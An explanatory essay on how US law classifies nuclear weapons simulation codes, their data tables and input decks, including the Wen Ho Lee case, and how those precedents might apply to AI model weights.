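# Classified weapons physics codes as a precedent for classifying AI model weights

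## What weapons codes and model weights are, and how US law controls them

A weapons physics code is a computer program that simulates how a nuclear explosive behaves. Scientists at the US weapons laboratories use these codes to design weapons and to judge whether stockpiled weapons would still work. The government keeps the codes classified. The same laboratories also write programs that apply much of the same physics to civilian problems such as reactor shielding, and they release some of these under lighter controls. The best known is MCNP, a Los Alamos code that simulates how neutrons and other radiation travel through matter. It is unclassified, but US export law restricts who can get it.

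For decades, then, officials have had to sort closely related software into different levels of control. They may face a similar problem with model weights, the learned numbers that determine how an AI model responds. If a model is trained on enough material about nuclear weapons, its weights could encode weapons knowledge, and someone would then have to decide which existing level of control, if any, fits the weights.

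### What a weapons physics code does

The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a study of computing at the weapons laboratories, describes a nuclear weapon as an energy amplifier. Chemical explosives set off fission, and a kilogram of fully fissioned plutonium releases roughly 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Because the amplification is so large, a small disturbance early on can greatly change the yield, so rough estimates are of limited use.

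A code must therefore simulate several processes together: the burning of the explosive, the response of metals to extreme pressure, the flow of material (hydrodynamics), and the movement of neutrons and X-rays (transport). Transport is usually among the most computationally demanding parts, because the code must track the direction and energy of the particles at every point in space, which makes six dimensions plus time.

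For most of the nuclear age, designers calculated how a device would behave, exploded it underground, and adjusted the models in the code until they matched the result. A code calibrated this way was reliable for small changes to a tested design, but not for much larger ones. After the voluntary testing moratorium of 1992, designers could no longer check their codes against new explosions. The weapons kept changing, because plutonium ages, manufacturers stop making some of the original materials, and each refurbishment moves a weapon a little further from the tested design. The laboratories now use simulation to certify weapons "in the absence of nuclear testing", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing*. The laboratory's later plan, *Shaping the Future of Nuclear Security*, describes an even larger role for simulation in design, manufacturing and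 certification by 2030.

The calculations range from one-dimensional runs that take minutes to a three-dimensional Los Alamos simulation that used 2,400 nodes of the Trinity supercomputer for six months. The National Academies concluded that even exascale machines (computers that perform a billion billion operations a second) could not predictively simulate the high explosive alone, which is only the first stage. Where prediction fails, designers use models fitted to experiments and old test data. A weapons code is therefore partly a record of the test program, and a rival who knew all the equations would still lack the information that came from testing.

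### Solver, data library and input deck

A simulation has three parts that secrecy rules can treat separately. The solver contains the equations and the numerical method. The data library contains tables of material properties that the solver reads. The input deck is a file describing one problem, including its geometry and materials.

Shielding gives a harmless example. When a narrow beam of gamma rays strikes a flat slab, the intensity that passes straight through is

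I = I0 exp(−μx)

where I0 is the intensity at the front face, x is the thickness of the slab, and μ measures how strongly the material removes radiation from the beam per centimeter. With μ = 0.5 per cm and x = 10 cm the exponent is −5, and exp(−5) is about 0.0067, so about 0.7% gets through.

The formula is the solver, and it is the same for lead, concrete or water. The library supplies the value of μ, which somebody had to measure or compute. The material and thickness are the deck. An engineer who doubles the slab to 20 cm changes only the deck, and the transmitted share falls to about 0.005%.

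The solver in a weapons code handles hydrodynamics and transport. The library holds equations of state (tables of how a material's density and internal energy vary with pressure and temperature), cross sections (the likelihood that a neutron will scatter, be absorbed or cause fission) and opacities (how strongly a material blocks X-rays). Los Alamos divides the work roughly this way, with one subprogram for integrated codes and another for physics models and data tables. The libraries are not large. Livermore told the National Academies' committee that a Monte Carlo transport run reads 100 to 300 megabytes of nuclear data at startup.

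The division between solver and library is not always as clear as in the shielding example. A model of how an explosive burns may contain constants fitted to experiments, and the programmer can put those constants in either the solver or the library.

### Model weights, training and fine-tuning

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The program itself is fairly short and consists mostly of repeated multiplication and addition. Differences between models' answers come almost entirely from their weights, of which a large model has many billions. To train a model, the developer starts with random numbers as weights, runs the model on a huge collection of text, measures how badly it predicts each next piece, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Fine-tuning changes the weights of an existing model through further training,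 usually on a smaller and more specialized collection. In the shielding example, the weights are closest to the library and the user's prompt is closest to the deck. The comparison is loose, because the weights also hold whatever procedures the model has acquired for using its data, and nobody can look up a fact in them the way an engineer looks up μ.

The first weights to pose the classification problem may well come from inside the weapons complex rather than from a commercial developer. The Los Alamos plan includes preparing the laboratory's data for AI use and AI models for its own missions. However, *National Nuclear Security Administration Cannot Continue With Business as Usual*, the National Academies' announcement of the 2023 study, says AI methods will probably complement simulation rather than replace it.

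### Restricted Data

The strictest level rests on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act, as quoted in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, defines Restricted Data as any data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, about producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or about generating energy from that material. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category under section 142.

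The supporting definitions in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* are broad. An "atomic weapon" can be a prototype or a test device. "Design" covers drawings, specifications, and the research and development data behind them. This definition fits much of what a weapons code contains.

Under *How is information initially determined to be RD?* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the Director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides whether new information is Restricted Data (RD). Besides considering the subject matter, the Director must find that unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defense and security. The Director weighs seven criteria, including whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would discredit the classification system, whether it would significantly help an adversary build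 a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If significant doubt remains, the Director must not classify the information. The Director starts from the presumption that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data and that mathematics and physics, as basic science, are unclassified.

This procedure is slightly at odds with the doctrine that Restricted Data is "born secret", or classified from the moment of its creation. In *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, Sinkula (2018) says both that the Act classifies such data at inception and that the Director makes an initial determination about new information. In practice, staff handle new defense-related nuclear information as Secret Restricted Data until the Director rules.

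The category can also include information that a private party produces without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify such information. They must do so in writing, and the department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register.

Once information is in the category, it comes out only by official decision, never automatically with age. Readers need both a clearance and a need to know. The Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* (2020) names weapon design codes explicitly among the contents of Sigma 18, one of the extra compartments within nuclear weapon data. The offense in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* concerns any document, model or information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data". (Congress presumably had physical mock-ups in mind when it wrote "model".)

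### National security information and UCNI

Most other government secrets are national security information, which presidents control by executive order. The Department of Defense handbook listed Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, as the governing order in 2020. Under this order, information becomes classified only when an official with original classification authority decides that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Nearly every executive agency has such officials. The information must fall within a listed field, such as intelligence or the development of weapons of mass destruction, and the official sets a date for automatic declassification. The government must also own the information, control it, or have had it produced. A company's own weights would meet that condition only if the government had commissioned them or taken control of them.

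Unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI) is a category of information that is restricted but not classified. Congress created it in 1981, and the Secretary of Energy administers it under another section of Title 42 of the U.S. Code. It covers unclassified information about the design of nuclear production and utilization facilities, the physical security of facilities and nuclear material, and the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. Weapons information qualifies only if the design, manufacture or use in question appeared in information that the government had declassified or removed from the Restricted Data category. The government can therefore use UCNI to restrict some weapons information that is no longer classified.

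The Secretary must also find that release would significantly increase the likelihood of illegal weapons production, or of theft, diversion or sabotage. In making this finding, the Secretary may consider what that likelihood would be if the information had never been available. The restrictions must be the minimum needed. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $100,000. The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* limits UCNI to government information, so these controls would ordinarily not cover private weights either. The Defense Department's own version of UCNI covers only physical security.

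### Export-controlled and open software

Export controls apply when a controlled item moves abroad, or when controlled technology or source code is released to a foreign national inside the United States, which the rules call a deemed export. An American in the United States needs no security clearance to run MCNP. The Department of Energy administers the rules for nuclear technology and assistance (Part 810), the Department of Commerce those for dual-use items (the Export Administration Regulations, or EAR), and the Department of State those for defense articles (the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR).

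Los Alamos reviews export questions separately from classification. Sinkula notes that a derivative classifier, the employee who checks documents against classification guides, may not decide export questions. A finding that a code is unclassified therefore does not settle whether it can be exported.

Open software is software to which no restriction applies. A laboratory must clear its codes before releasing them, but no agency administers them after release. According to the Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999), a list of past declassifications, guidance from 1946 declassified methods of applied mathematics and computation, including shock hydrodynamics, "if illustrated on declassified subjects". An author could publish a method with a harmless worked problem, but not with a weapon as the example. Declassification is also hard to reverse, because the Energy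 Department cannot reclassify Restricted Data that it has properly declassified.

### Which level would fit weights?

If model weights come to contain weapons knowledge, which of these levels fits them, and what each would require, will depend largely on who made the weights and where the knowledge came from.

| Level | When it might fit model weights | What it would require |
| --- | --- | --- |
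| Restricted Data | The weights convey data within the statutory definition, and release would pose undue risk. Private weights need a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy. | Classified computer systems; users with a clearance and a need to know |
| National security information | The government owns, commissioned or controls the weights, and an authorized official expects damage from disclosure. | Similar protection, with a date for declassification |
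| UCNI | The weights are unclassified government information in a listed subject, and release would significantly raise the risk of illegal weapons production, theft, diversion or sabotage. | Limits on access, storage and transmission |
| Export control | The weights fall under Part 810, the EAR or the ITAR. | Authorization where the rules demand it, for transfers abroad and to foreign nationals at home |
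| Open release | None of these restrictions applies. | For a weapons laboratory, review before publication |

The classification system was built around documents, and the main difficulty in applying it to weights is removing classified information from them. The Energy Department distinguishes an item of information from the document that conveys it, and reviewers can release a document that mixes classified and unclassified information once they have deleted every classified item. The Los Alamos definition of a document already includes computer memory, programs and output, so a file of weights could plausibly count as one. But a reviewer cannot delete a passage from weights. Further training may stop a model from giving a particular answer, but it is hard to prove that the knowledge is gone.

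Under the marking rules that Sinkula describes, a document takes the highest classification level and the highest category of anything in it. If the same rule were applied literally to model weights, one item of Restricted Data that nobody could remove would put an entire general-purpose model under Restricted Data controls, including its capabilities unrelated to weapons.

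## Which parts of a weapons code are classified

Much of what goes into a weapons code is ordinary physics and numerical analysis that anyone can study. Officials classify the code because of what the laboratories have added. A US government list of classification topics shows where they have drawn the line by pairing open items with classified ones. The surviving text has no date or named issuer, but it is probably later than December 1993 because it treats the number, names and dates of all US nuclear tests as public. The Department of Energy first disclosed that month that it had kept a fifth of the tests secret, according to its *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997). The list may no longer be in force, so it is better evidence of how officials have reasoned than of the current rules.

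Several of its entries depend on the term "design information", which covers anything needed to build a nuclear device and anything that helps a reader understand how one works.

### The solver

Under the list, the classification of most solvers depends more on how people use them than on their equations. The basic theory of hydrodynamics and radiation transport is open as long as nobody applies it to the design of nuclear explosives. The same work becomes classified when it reveals a weapon design interest or is important to weapon design. Transport theory, methods and codes are also open, except for transport codes "authoritatively identified" as used or useful for designing weapons.

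The 1946 guidance that declassified computing methods also covered theoretical methods for finding equations of state and opacities, according to the Department of Energy's list of past declassifications. An author could therefore publish the method for computing a table even if the table itself was secret. By 1948 officials no longer required harmless illustrations, and mathematics and computational methods were unclassified as long as they did not reveal information classified for other reasons.

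A few methods are themselves classified. For example, the general theory of how the boundary between two fluids becomes unstable is unclassified, but methods for calculating how materials mix inside a weapon are classified. A laboratory could not make a solver that uses these methods releasable by deleting a data file.

The list also classifies every description of a code developed or used for weapon design, except the code's name. Officials are allowed to say that some unspecified design codes include multidimensional hydrodynamics, radiation transport and fusion. Read literally, the classification rule would forbid much that is now public, such as the run time and computer size that the National Academies published for a Los Alamos weapons simulation. Either officials have relaxed the rule or they take "description" to mean something narrower, perhaps an account of the algorithms.

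The Department of Energy review group thought the policy on codes was out of date. Officials had written it when weapons designers were alone in having massive computers and sophisticated simulations, and by the 1990s many research centers had both. The group also expected researchers without clearances to help improve and verify the methods. It recommended that a new code be classified if any of the following held:

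- It contains weapon design information.
- Its developers have normalized it to nuclear tests or other classified experiments, meaning that they adjusted it until its answers matched the measurements.
- It contains classified material properties.
- It uses, or refers to, special methods or combinations of methods specific to weapons.

Under the normalization test, fitting constants to test data makes a code classified, whether the constants are in the solver or the library. The word "combinations" means that a solver could be secret even if every method in it had appeared in a journal.

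The group did not propose such an examination for existing codes, and those already classified would stay classified. An old code and a new one with the same contents could therefore have been classified differently.

### The data library

Under the list, a code written for an unclassified program is itself unclassified, as are its results, unless they reveal weapon design information or classified material properties, such as equations of state or opacities.

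Under the current regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?*, officials presume that a material property is Restricted Data if it concerns conditions achieved in nuclear explosions and is "principally useful only for design and analysis of nuclear weapons". A property of hot, dense matter that astrophysicists need as much as weapons designers do would not obviously meet the usefulness condition, however extreme the temperature. Officials presume that the physical and chemical properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys and compounds at standard temperature and pressure are not Restricted Data. The regulation contains no presumption about material properties in the wide range of conditions between standard temperature and pressure and a nuclear explosion.

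The 1997 review group proposed sorting the tables mainly by element. In the Department of Energy report, equations of state for elements with atomic numbers above 89, which include uranium and plutonium, would stay classified, and those for lighter elements would generally be open. Opacity data on those heavy elements could be classified only at temperatures that laboratory experiments could not reach, so more of the data would become open as more powerful experimental facilities were built.

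The group made one large exception, for any equation of state or opacity data that was already classified and used in weapons design calculations. This data would remain classified, whatever the element, because it might reflect what designers had learned by comparing calculations with classified experiments. The same light element can therefore have two tables, an unclassified one computed from open theory and a classified one corrected against classified measurements.

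Under another rule in the report, an analysis is classified if it extrapolates from material properties in the open range to properties in the classified range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shielding material has a μ of 0.5 per cm at one unit of photon energy and 0.25 at two units. The formula μ = 0.5/E fits both points and gives 0.1 at five units. If values above four units were classified, this calculation would be classified too, even though its inputs were public and the arithmetic was simple.

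The Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet that helps records reviewers outside the department spot possible nuclear secrets, lists "equation of state" as a warning term in documents on weapon design, use or testing. A reviewer who finds the term in such a document refers the document to the department instead of judging whether the data are classified.

### The input deck

The rules apply more directly to the deck, because a deck for a weapon describes that weapon. The list classifies the physical arrangements, masses, shapes and dimensions of materials suitable for use in nuclear weapons, with no exception for primitive or obsolete designs. The current presumption on detailed designs also covers retired weapons. A deck for a warhead retired decades ago is therefore Restricted Data, just like one for a warhead in service. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, copied decks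 that officials described as electronic blueprints of US weapons.

Decks for laboratory experiments are less clear-cut. The Department of Energy review group proposed judging an experiment by how closely its configuration resembles a weapon. The experiment would be open if its scale, geometry, material or energy source differs significantly from a weapon's and its relative dimensions give no design information. The second condition is there because a scaled-down object keeps its proportions, such as the ratio between the thicknesses of two layers. A deck would presumably have the same status as the experiment it simulates.

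The shielding calculation from the previous section shows how the parts interact. All three rows below use the formula I = I0 exp(−μx), which anyone may publish. The adjusted value of μ is invented for this example.

| Value of μ in the library | Slab in the deck | Status of the package |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 per cm, from a published table | 10 cm of an ordinary shielding wall | Open |
| 0.52 per cm, adjusted to fit a classified experiment | The same wall | Classified because of the library |
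| 0.50 per cm, from a published table | The dimensions of a weapon part | Classified because of the deck |

About 0.67% of the radiation gets through the wall with the published table, and about 0.55% with the adjusted table. This seemingly small correction is the part that required a classified experiment.

A laboratory could not safely release the adjusted version even if it locked the table inside a compiled program. A user could run the program once with a slab of known thickness, rearrange the formula to μ = −ln(I/I0)/x, insert I/I0 = 0.0055 and x = 10 cm, and recover 0.52. Recovery would be much harder in a real simulation, where each answer depends on many table entries at once, but this risk is why the list applies the same test to a code's results as to the code.

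### When the usefulness of an open code is a secret

The names of codes used for weapon design are open, but one entry in the list classifies the fact that an unclassified code is used or useful for weapon design. A public list of design codes could therefore include classified codes but not unclassified ones. If an official authoritatively identified an open transport code as useful for weapons, that statement would be classified. On a literal reading of the entry on transport codes, the code would become classified too.

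The rule applies classification by association, which Sinkula defines as combining unclassified facts in a specific way that produces a classified statement. For example, the fact that weapons designers use a particular code to calculate transport may be classified, even though the code's existence and the designers' need to calculate transport are both unclassified.

The rule is presumably meant to keep a country starting a weapons program from learning which of the many open transport codes the experienced laboratories trust. An official endorsement would save that country time and remove some doubt. The Department of Energy review group had this sort of benefit in mind when it wrote that officials must closely guard information confirming the technical merits of different approaches to weapon development. It also argued that information already in circulation may deserve to stay classified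 if declassifying it would remove significant uncertainties for some potential adversaries.

To preserve the uncertainty, staff cannot comment even on what outsiders have guessed. As Sinkula explains, the Energy Department's "No Comment" policy bars employees from telling people without clearances whether classified information in the open literature is accurate, technically sound or classified. If a magazine article claimed that an open code was useful for weapon design, a laboratory scientist could neither confirm nor deny it.

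Such a rule cannot hide from a competent physicist that the general capability of a code as widely known as MCNP is relevant to weapons work. The 1997 review distinguished scientific facts, which any skilled investigator can eventually discover, from facts about human decisions, which an adversary can learn only through spying or disclosure. Whether a code is used for weapons work is a fact about a human decision, but whether it could be useful is closer to a scientific fact, because anyone with a copy can run it on a given transport problem and compare the answer with published measurements. Los Alamos also openly describes what MCNP does and where it comes from, and officials may say openly that weapons codes calculate radiation transport, so a physicist can make the connection without help.

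Whether weapons designers use MCNP, for which calculations, and how far they trust the results are matters of decision and experience, which can stay secret for a long time if the staff are disciplined. So the rule can still protect some information about the use of a famous code, though much less than its wording implies.

The Department of Energy's *Report of the Weaponization and Weapons Production and Military Use Working Group* (1997), an appendix to the main review of the classification system, found that classified associations were often hard to maintain, sometimes ineffective and costly, and could create a false sense of protection. The rules also applied to mundane matters. A commercially available pressure sensor can never be classified, but staff could not link one to a specific weapon, because its pressure range might reveal a classified value. Sometimes even an expert's trip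 to a particular facility was classified. The group advised the department to discourage association rules as far as possible.

The working group had a similar complaint about "keystones". For one electrical component, officials had left most of the design open and classified a single circuit, hoping that this would protect the whole component. The group concluded that it had not worked. Releasing a solver while withholding its data table relies on the same hope, although a table derived from nuclear tests is presumably far harder to reconstruct than a circuit.

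A dissent in the Department of Energy appendix contains a reasonable reply to all this. The group had recommended declassifying certain radar frequencies because an adversary could intercept them during flight tests. Lt. Col. Edward Saunders of the Defense Nuclear Agency objected that a developing country might lack the equipment to do so, and that secrecy could at least delay it. The same reasoning applies to MCNP, since an inference that is obvious to an established weapons laboratory may be less obvious to a small group that has never run a transport calculation. But the delay is probably short, because MCNP is among the best-known codes in its field.

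### Fusion codes after the declassifications of the 1990s

These rules are hard to apply to fusion research because some of its simulations closely resemble weapons calculations. One of the two main branches, magnetic confinement, holds a hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The other, inertial confinement, uses lasers or particle beams to compress and heat a tiny target of fusion fuel until it ignites. The Department of Energy's 1996 booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* compares the resulting microexplosion to a miniature thermonuclear weapon.

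In 1955 the government disclosed only that it was interested in a controlled fusion reactor and where the work was under way. By 1959 it had declassified everything about its magnetic fusion program, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2002).

Inertial fusion was declassified later and only in part. The disclosures of December 1993 included key information about fusion energy, but in 1996 the Department of Energy still treated target designs and operating information as Restricted Data if they were particularly revealing of weapons technology. Today, officials presume that magnetic confinement technology is unclassified but make no such presumption for inertial confinement. The 2026 warning list still includes "direct drive", a term for one way of compressing a target.

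Neither the topic list's entries on codes nor the 1997 recommendations specifically address inertial fusion codes, so their treatment has to be inferred from the general rules. A code written for fusion energy research could be open even if it coupled hydrodynamics and radiation transport much as a weapons code does. It would become classified if its developers added weapon opacities or tuned it to nuclear tests, and an input deck describing a classified target would make the package containing it secret.

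Fusion research also weakened the case for keeping some of the data secret. The Department of Energy review group noted that the ability to calculate and measure opacities was becoming widespread and had uses in international fusion work. It recommended leaving theoretical methods open, except for weapon-specific techniques that had been normalized or validated with nuclear test data. Fusion scientists whose codes descended from classified ones would have gained less, because existing classified codes were to stay classified. Declassifying a target would not have declassified the code that simulated it, so a laboratory that wanted an open code might have had to write a new one.

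### Counterparts in an AI model

An AI model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) and its training code correspond most closely to the solver. They consist of general mathematics that works the same way whatever the text is about, so the reasoning that keeps transport theory unclassified would apply to them too. The exceptions would also apply. If a weapons laboratory wrote a training program that scored a model by how well it reproduced classified test results, the program would contain, or at least refer to, weapon-specific methods. The case is harder if the laboratory runs an ordinary training program many times and keeps whichever settings produce the best match to the classified tests. The settings would be a handful of unremarkable numbers, but the laboratory would arguably have normalized the program to classified data.

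Training data correspond to the experiments and tables from which a library is built. A file of weapon opacities is already classified and stays classified when it is added to a training set. Collections of open documents are harder to judge. Sinkula distinguishes association from compilation, in which the selection, arrangement or completeness of many items adds enough value to justify classification. A chosen set of public papers on weapons physics could be a classified compilation even if every paper in it remained free to read. For possible Restricted Data, classification would require either an applicable topic in a classification guide or a decision by the Director of the Office of Classification. The "Keystone Principle" also forbids splitting classified information into components that are all unclassified.

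Officials could judge prompts as they judge input decks. A prompt that gives the dimensions of a weapon part is classified whichever model receives it, while a question about reactor shielding is not. Sinkula describes how an e-mail recipient can create a classified association by adding comments to a harmless message. A user could do the same in a long conversation with a model by supplying one unclassified fact at a time.

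If officials extended the rule about useful open codes to AI, a government finding that a particular public model was useful for weapon design could itself be classified. The model's developer might then need cleared staff to learn why the government was worried. The argument for secrecy would again be that the finding would tell an adversary which model to use. The working group's objections would also apply, since anyone with access to the model could test it.

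It is less clear which rule would govern the weights. A training program derives them from data, as scientists derive a table from experiments, which suggests judging them by whether they reveal classified properties or designs. But they also do much of what a solver does, and officials have mostly judged solvers by what people use them for.

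## Who may see, copy and change a classified code

To open a classified weapons code, a person must have a security clearance, a need to know, an account on a suitable classified network and, if the material belongs to a Sigma category, authorization for that category. The current rules are in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data*, an order dated August 5, 2026. It replaced a 2011 order and abolished Sigma 18, the category that had listed weapon design codes by name.

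### Clearance, need to know, Sigma category, network

The Energy Department grants two clearances, L and Q. An L holder may see Restricted Data only up to the Confidential level, while a Q holder may see it up to Top Secret. People from other agencies need a Top Secret clearance, a briefing on Restricted Data, and a further briefing on "critical nuclear weapon design information". That label covers Secret and Top Secret data that reveal how a nuclear weapon works or how its components are designed, and it would almost certainly apply to a weapon design code.

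In addition to holding a clearance, a person must need the specific information for an authorized government task, and whoever sends the data must verify that need first. A Q-cleared metallurgist, for example, is not entitled to a transport code that her work does not use.

The three Sigma categories now active narrow access further. Sigma 14 covers ways someone might detonate a US weapon without authority or block its authorized use. Sigma 15 covers the design of the systems that control use, and Sigma 20 covers certain designs for improvised nuclear devices.

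Staff may put nuclear weapon data only on networks that restrict each item to people with the right clearance, a need to know for that item, and any Sigma authorization it requires. They may not put Sigma data on SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret information.

The U.S. Department of Energy's order requires staff to keep the number of copies to a minimum. Before sending a copy to another site, they must confirm that the site has a facility clearance and suitable storage. The order requires item-by-item accounting only for Top Secret data, so a laboratory does not have to keep a register of its copies of a Secret code under this order, though other security rules also apply.

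### Sigma 18, from 2011 to 2026

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2011) created the Sigma 18 category in July 2011 for information that would help another country build a credible weapon from a proven US design, with little research and no nuclear testing. The category included complete weapon designs and weapon design codes. The document also abolished ten older categories, including Sigmas 1 and 2, which had covered the theory and complete design of thermonuclear and fission weapons.

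The government may have tried to create such a compartment earlier. According to *China*, a Congressional Research Service report on suspected espionage last updated in 2006, the government set up Sigma 16 for weapons design data in October 2001. The 2011 order lists Sigma 16 as "not used", but lists the ten abolished categories as obsolete. Perhaps officials announced Sigma 16 but never put it into operation.

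Inside the weapons complex (the three weapons laboratories, the production plants, the Nevada test site and their federal managers), Sigma 18 added almost nothing to the requirements of a Q clearance. The U.S. Department of Energy presumed that Q-cleared staff who needed the information were authorized to have it, and it did not run Sigma 18 as a managed program there. Files on a laboratory's classified network did not need a Sigma 18 mark until someone printed them or sent them elsewhere. For Sigmas 14, 15 and 20, however, the department authorized each person individually, not by division or by job category such as "engineers".

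A visitor from another agency also had to submit a request at least 15 working days ahead and get formal approval from headquarters. The approval lasted at most a year unless officials renewed it. A military officer with a Secret clearance and the design information briefing could see other Secret design data but not Sigma 18.

Under the order's note on compilation, a collection of documents needed the Sigma 18 mark only if it amounted to a complete design. Documents separated from the collection lost the mark but kept their own classifications. For example, a file giving a component's contours and another giving its materials and masses might have been Sigma 18 together but ordinary Secret Restricted Data apart. The note probably mattered less for codes. The order listed design codes separately, so they were Sigma 18 whether or not a design was stored with them.

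The 2026 order gives no reason for abolishing Sigma 18. Officials may have decided that the category did too little within the complex to be worth maintaining. Abolishing the compartment did not declassify the codes, which are still Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. The table shows what changed for a Secret code that reveals design information.

| | Under Sigma 18 | Since August 5, 2026 |
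| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff of the weapons complex | Q clearance and need to know | The same |
| Staff of other agencies | Top Secret clearance, need to know, and formal approval for up to a year | Top Secret clearance, need to know, and briefings on Restricted Data and design information |
| Marking outside the site network | Restricted Data and Sigma 18 | Restricted Data and critical nuclear weapon design information |
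| SIPRNet | Prohibited | No Sigma prohibition, but the network must be able to enforce need to know for the specific data |

The rules for outsiders are looser mainly because they require less central approval. A laboratory that sends nuclear weapon data to another agency must still confirm the recipient's clearance through a headquarters coordinator. But the rules are stricter than the 2011 rule for an officer with only a Secret clearance, who can no longer see any critical design information.

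### New versions of codes and weights

Programmers change codes all the time, and both orders require staff to review any nuclear weapon data whose content has changed for Sigma content and mark them accordingly. The same rule applies to all new nuclear weapon data. Unmodified old data can keep their markings, even obsolete ones, while cleared people read and use them. Under the U.S. Department of Energy order of 2026, staff must review these old data when someone wants to distribute them.

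Reviewing changes is manageable for an ordinary code. A programmer who corrects how a code prints its results may change 20 lines out of a million, and a reviewer can compare the two versions and read those 20 lines.

A reviewer cannot do the same with model weights. Fine-tuning in the usual way changes nearly all of the weights by small amounts, so a comparison of the old and new files would be a list of billions of differences, none of which means anything on its own. Read literally, the rule would require a full review after every run. Suppose a laboratory does 20 runs a week and saves ten versions from each, and a review takes one person a working day. That is 200 days of review for each week of work, or 40 full-time reviewers. (The numbers are invented, but they are not extravagant for an active research group.)

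The rule would also have an odd effect on safety work. A laboratory could keep using an old model unchanged without a review, but fine-tuning it to refuse questions about weapons would modify the data and so require one.

A more practical approach would be for each new version to inherit the highest classification found in the original model or the new training data, along with every Sigma category of both. Reviewers would then examine only versions that someone wanted to distribute or to treat as less sensitive. This would take little effort, but almost nothing would ever move to a lower level. Engineers could also leave the original weights untouched and train a small separate set that modifies the model's behavior. That set would still be new data, and the two together might reveal something that neither does alone.

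Sigma 20 would most likely be the relevant category for a model outside the weapons complex. A commercial model is unlikely to have learned how the controls on US warheads work, but it might produce a workable idea for an improvised nuclear device. The 2026 order gives the director of the Office of Nuclear Threat Science the final decision on Sigma 20, so a developer could not decide for itself whether the category applied.

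### What Wen Ho Lee copied

Access rules offer much less protection against someone who already satisfies them. Wen Ho Lee, an engineer, held a Q clearance and worked from 1980 to December 1998 in X Division, the Los Alamos group that designs thermonuclear weapons, according to the December 1999 *Indictment* from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico. Lee said he had worked on five codes, two of which were classified because they are used to develop weapons, according to Lowe's FBI affidavit.

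The grand jury charged that in 1993 and 1994 Lee moved classified files from the laboratory's secure computers to its open ones, where he kept them in 19 archives. It described 15 of the archives as Secret Restricted Data and four as Confidential. It said he copied 16 of the 19 onto nine portable tapes and made a tenth tape of newer material in 1997. Together, the archives contained every part of a weapons simulation.

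| Part | Contents of the archives |
| --- | --- |
| Source codes | Complete design codes for both stages of a thermonuclear weapon, a code for calculating yield, and an unclassified program for comparing predictions with test results |
| Data files | Equations of state, opacities and neutron cross sections, some classified and some not |
| Input decks | Dimensions and materials of particular devices, with 23 decks in one archive alone |

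The tenth tape held the laboratory's latest code for the first stage and an input deck for a modern device. The yield code on some of the earlier tapes contained factors that its developers had normalized to tested weapons.

Some of the archives were mostly unclassified. One that Lee copied to tape held 22 unclassified files and three Confidential ones, and the indictment lists the whole archive as Confidential. This follows the usual rule that a mixed document takes the highest classification of any of its parts, and it is one reason the two sides later described the same tapes so differently.

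Attorney General Reno and FBI Director Freeh testified in *Statement for the Record* (2000) that the classified data in the Wen Ho Lee case was equivalent to 400,000 pages. Orr, citing court documents, reported at least 806 megabytes in *Data from classified system fuels legal debate in Wen Ho Lee case*. The two figures are consistent, since they work out to about 2,000 characters a page.

The markings on the files became a central issue. When Lee copied the files, they were marked "Protect as Restricted Data", a handling label for large and changing bodies of scientific data, and were not formally Secret or Confidential. The Congressional Research Service reports that the government raised the classification only after dismissing Lee in March 1999, which both sides reportedly agreed on. His lawyers said the label ranked fifth among nine levels of protection. They also argued, according to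 the Los Angeles Times (2000), that Lee had protected the files adequately given "their limited significance".

Reno and Freeh insisted that the classification of the information had not changed. Both accounts could be true. Restricted Data is born secret, so the contents could have been classified from the beginning, whatever the file's label. But a label that called for lighter protection made it easier for Lee to argue that he had not knowingly mishandled secrets. Judge James Parker left the question for a later motion, and the case ended two weeks afterwards.

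### The charges, the plea and the missing tapes

Prosecutors indicted Lee on 59 counts but never charged him with espionage. Twenty-nine counts concerned tampering with or removing Restricted Data, one for each archive and each tape. The other 30 covered the ten tapes, with one count per tape for receiving Restricted Data, one for gathering defense information and one for retaining it. The most serious counts carried a maximum sentence of life in prison and required proof that Lee intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

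The government had difficulty establishing Lee's intent. When the judge ordered prosecutors to name the country Lee had meant to help, they named eight places, including China, Taiwan, Australia and Switzerland. By then they were suggesting that he might have wanted the files to improve his job prospects abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service, Lee wrote in a 2001 book that the tapes were backups in case he lost his files.

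Lee spent about nine months in jail, much of it in solitary confinement. In August 2000 an FBI agent admitted that he had wrongly accused Lee of deceiving a colleague, and several senior weapons scientists disputed the value of the files. Parker then decided to release Lee on bail. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Memorandum Opinion* (2000), he wrote that the government had never presented direct evidence that Lee intended to harm the country, and that the circumstantial evidence had weakened.

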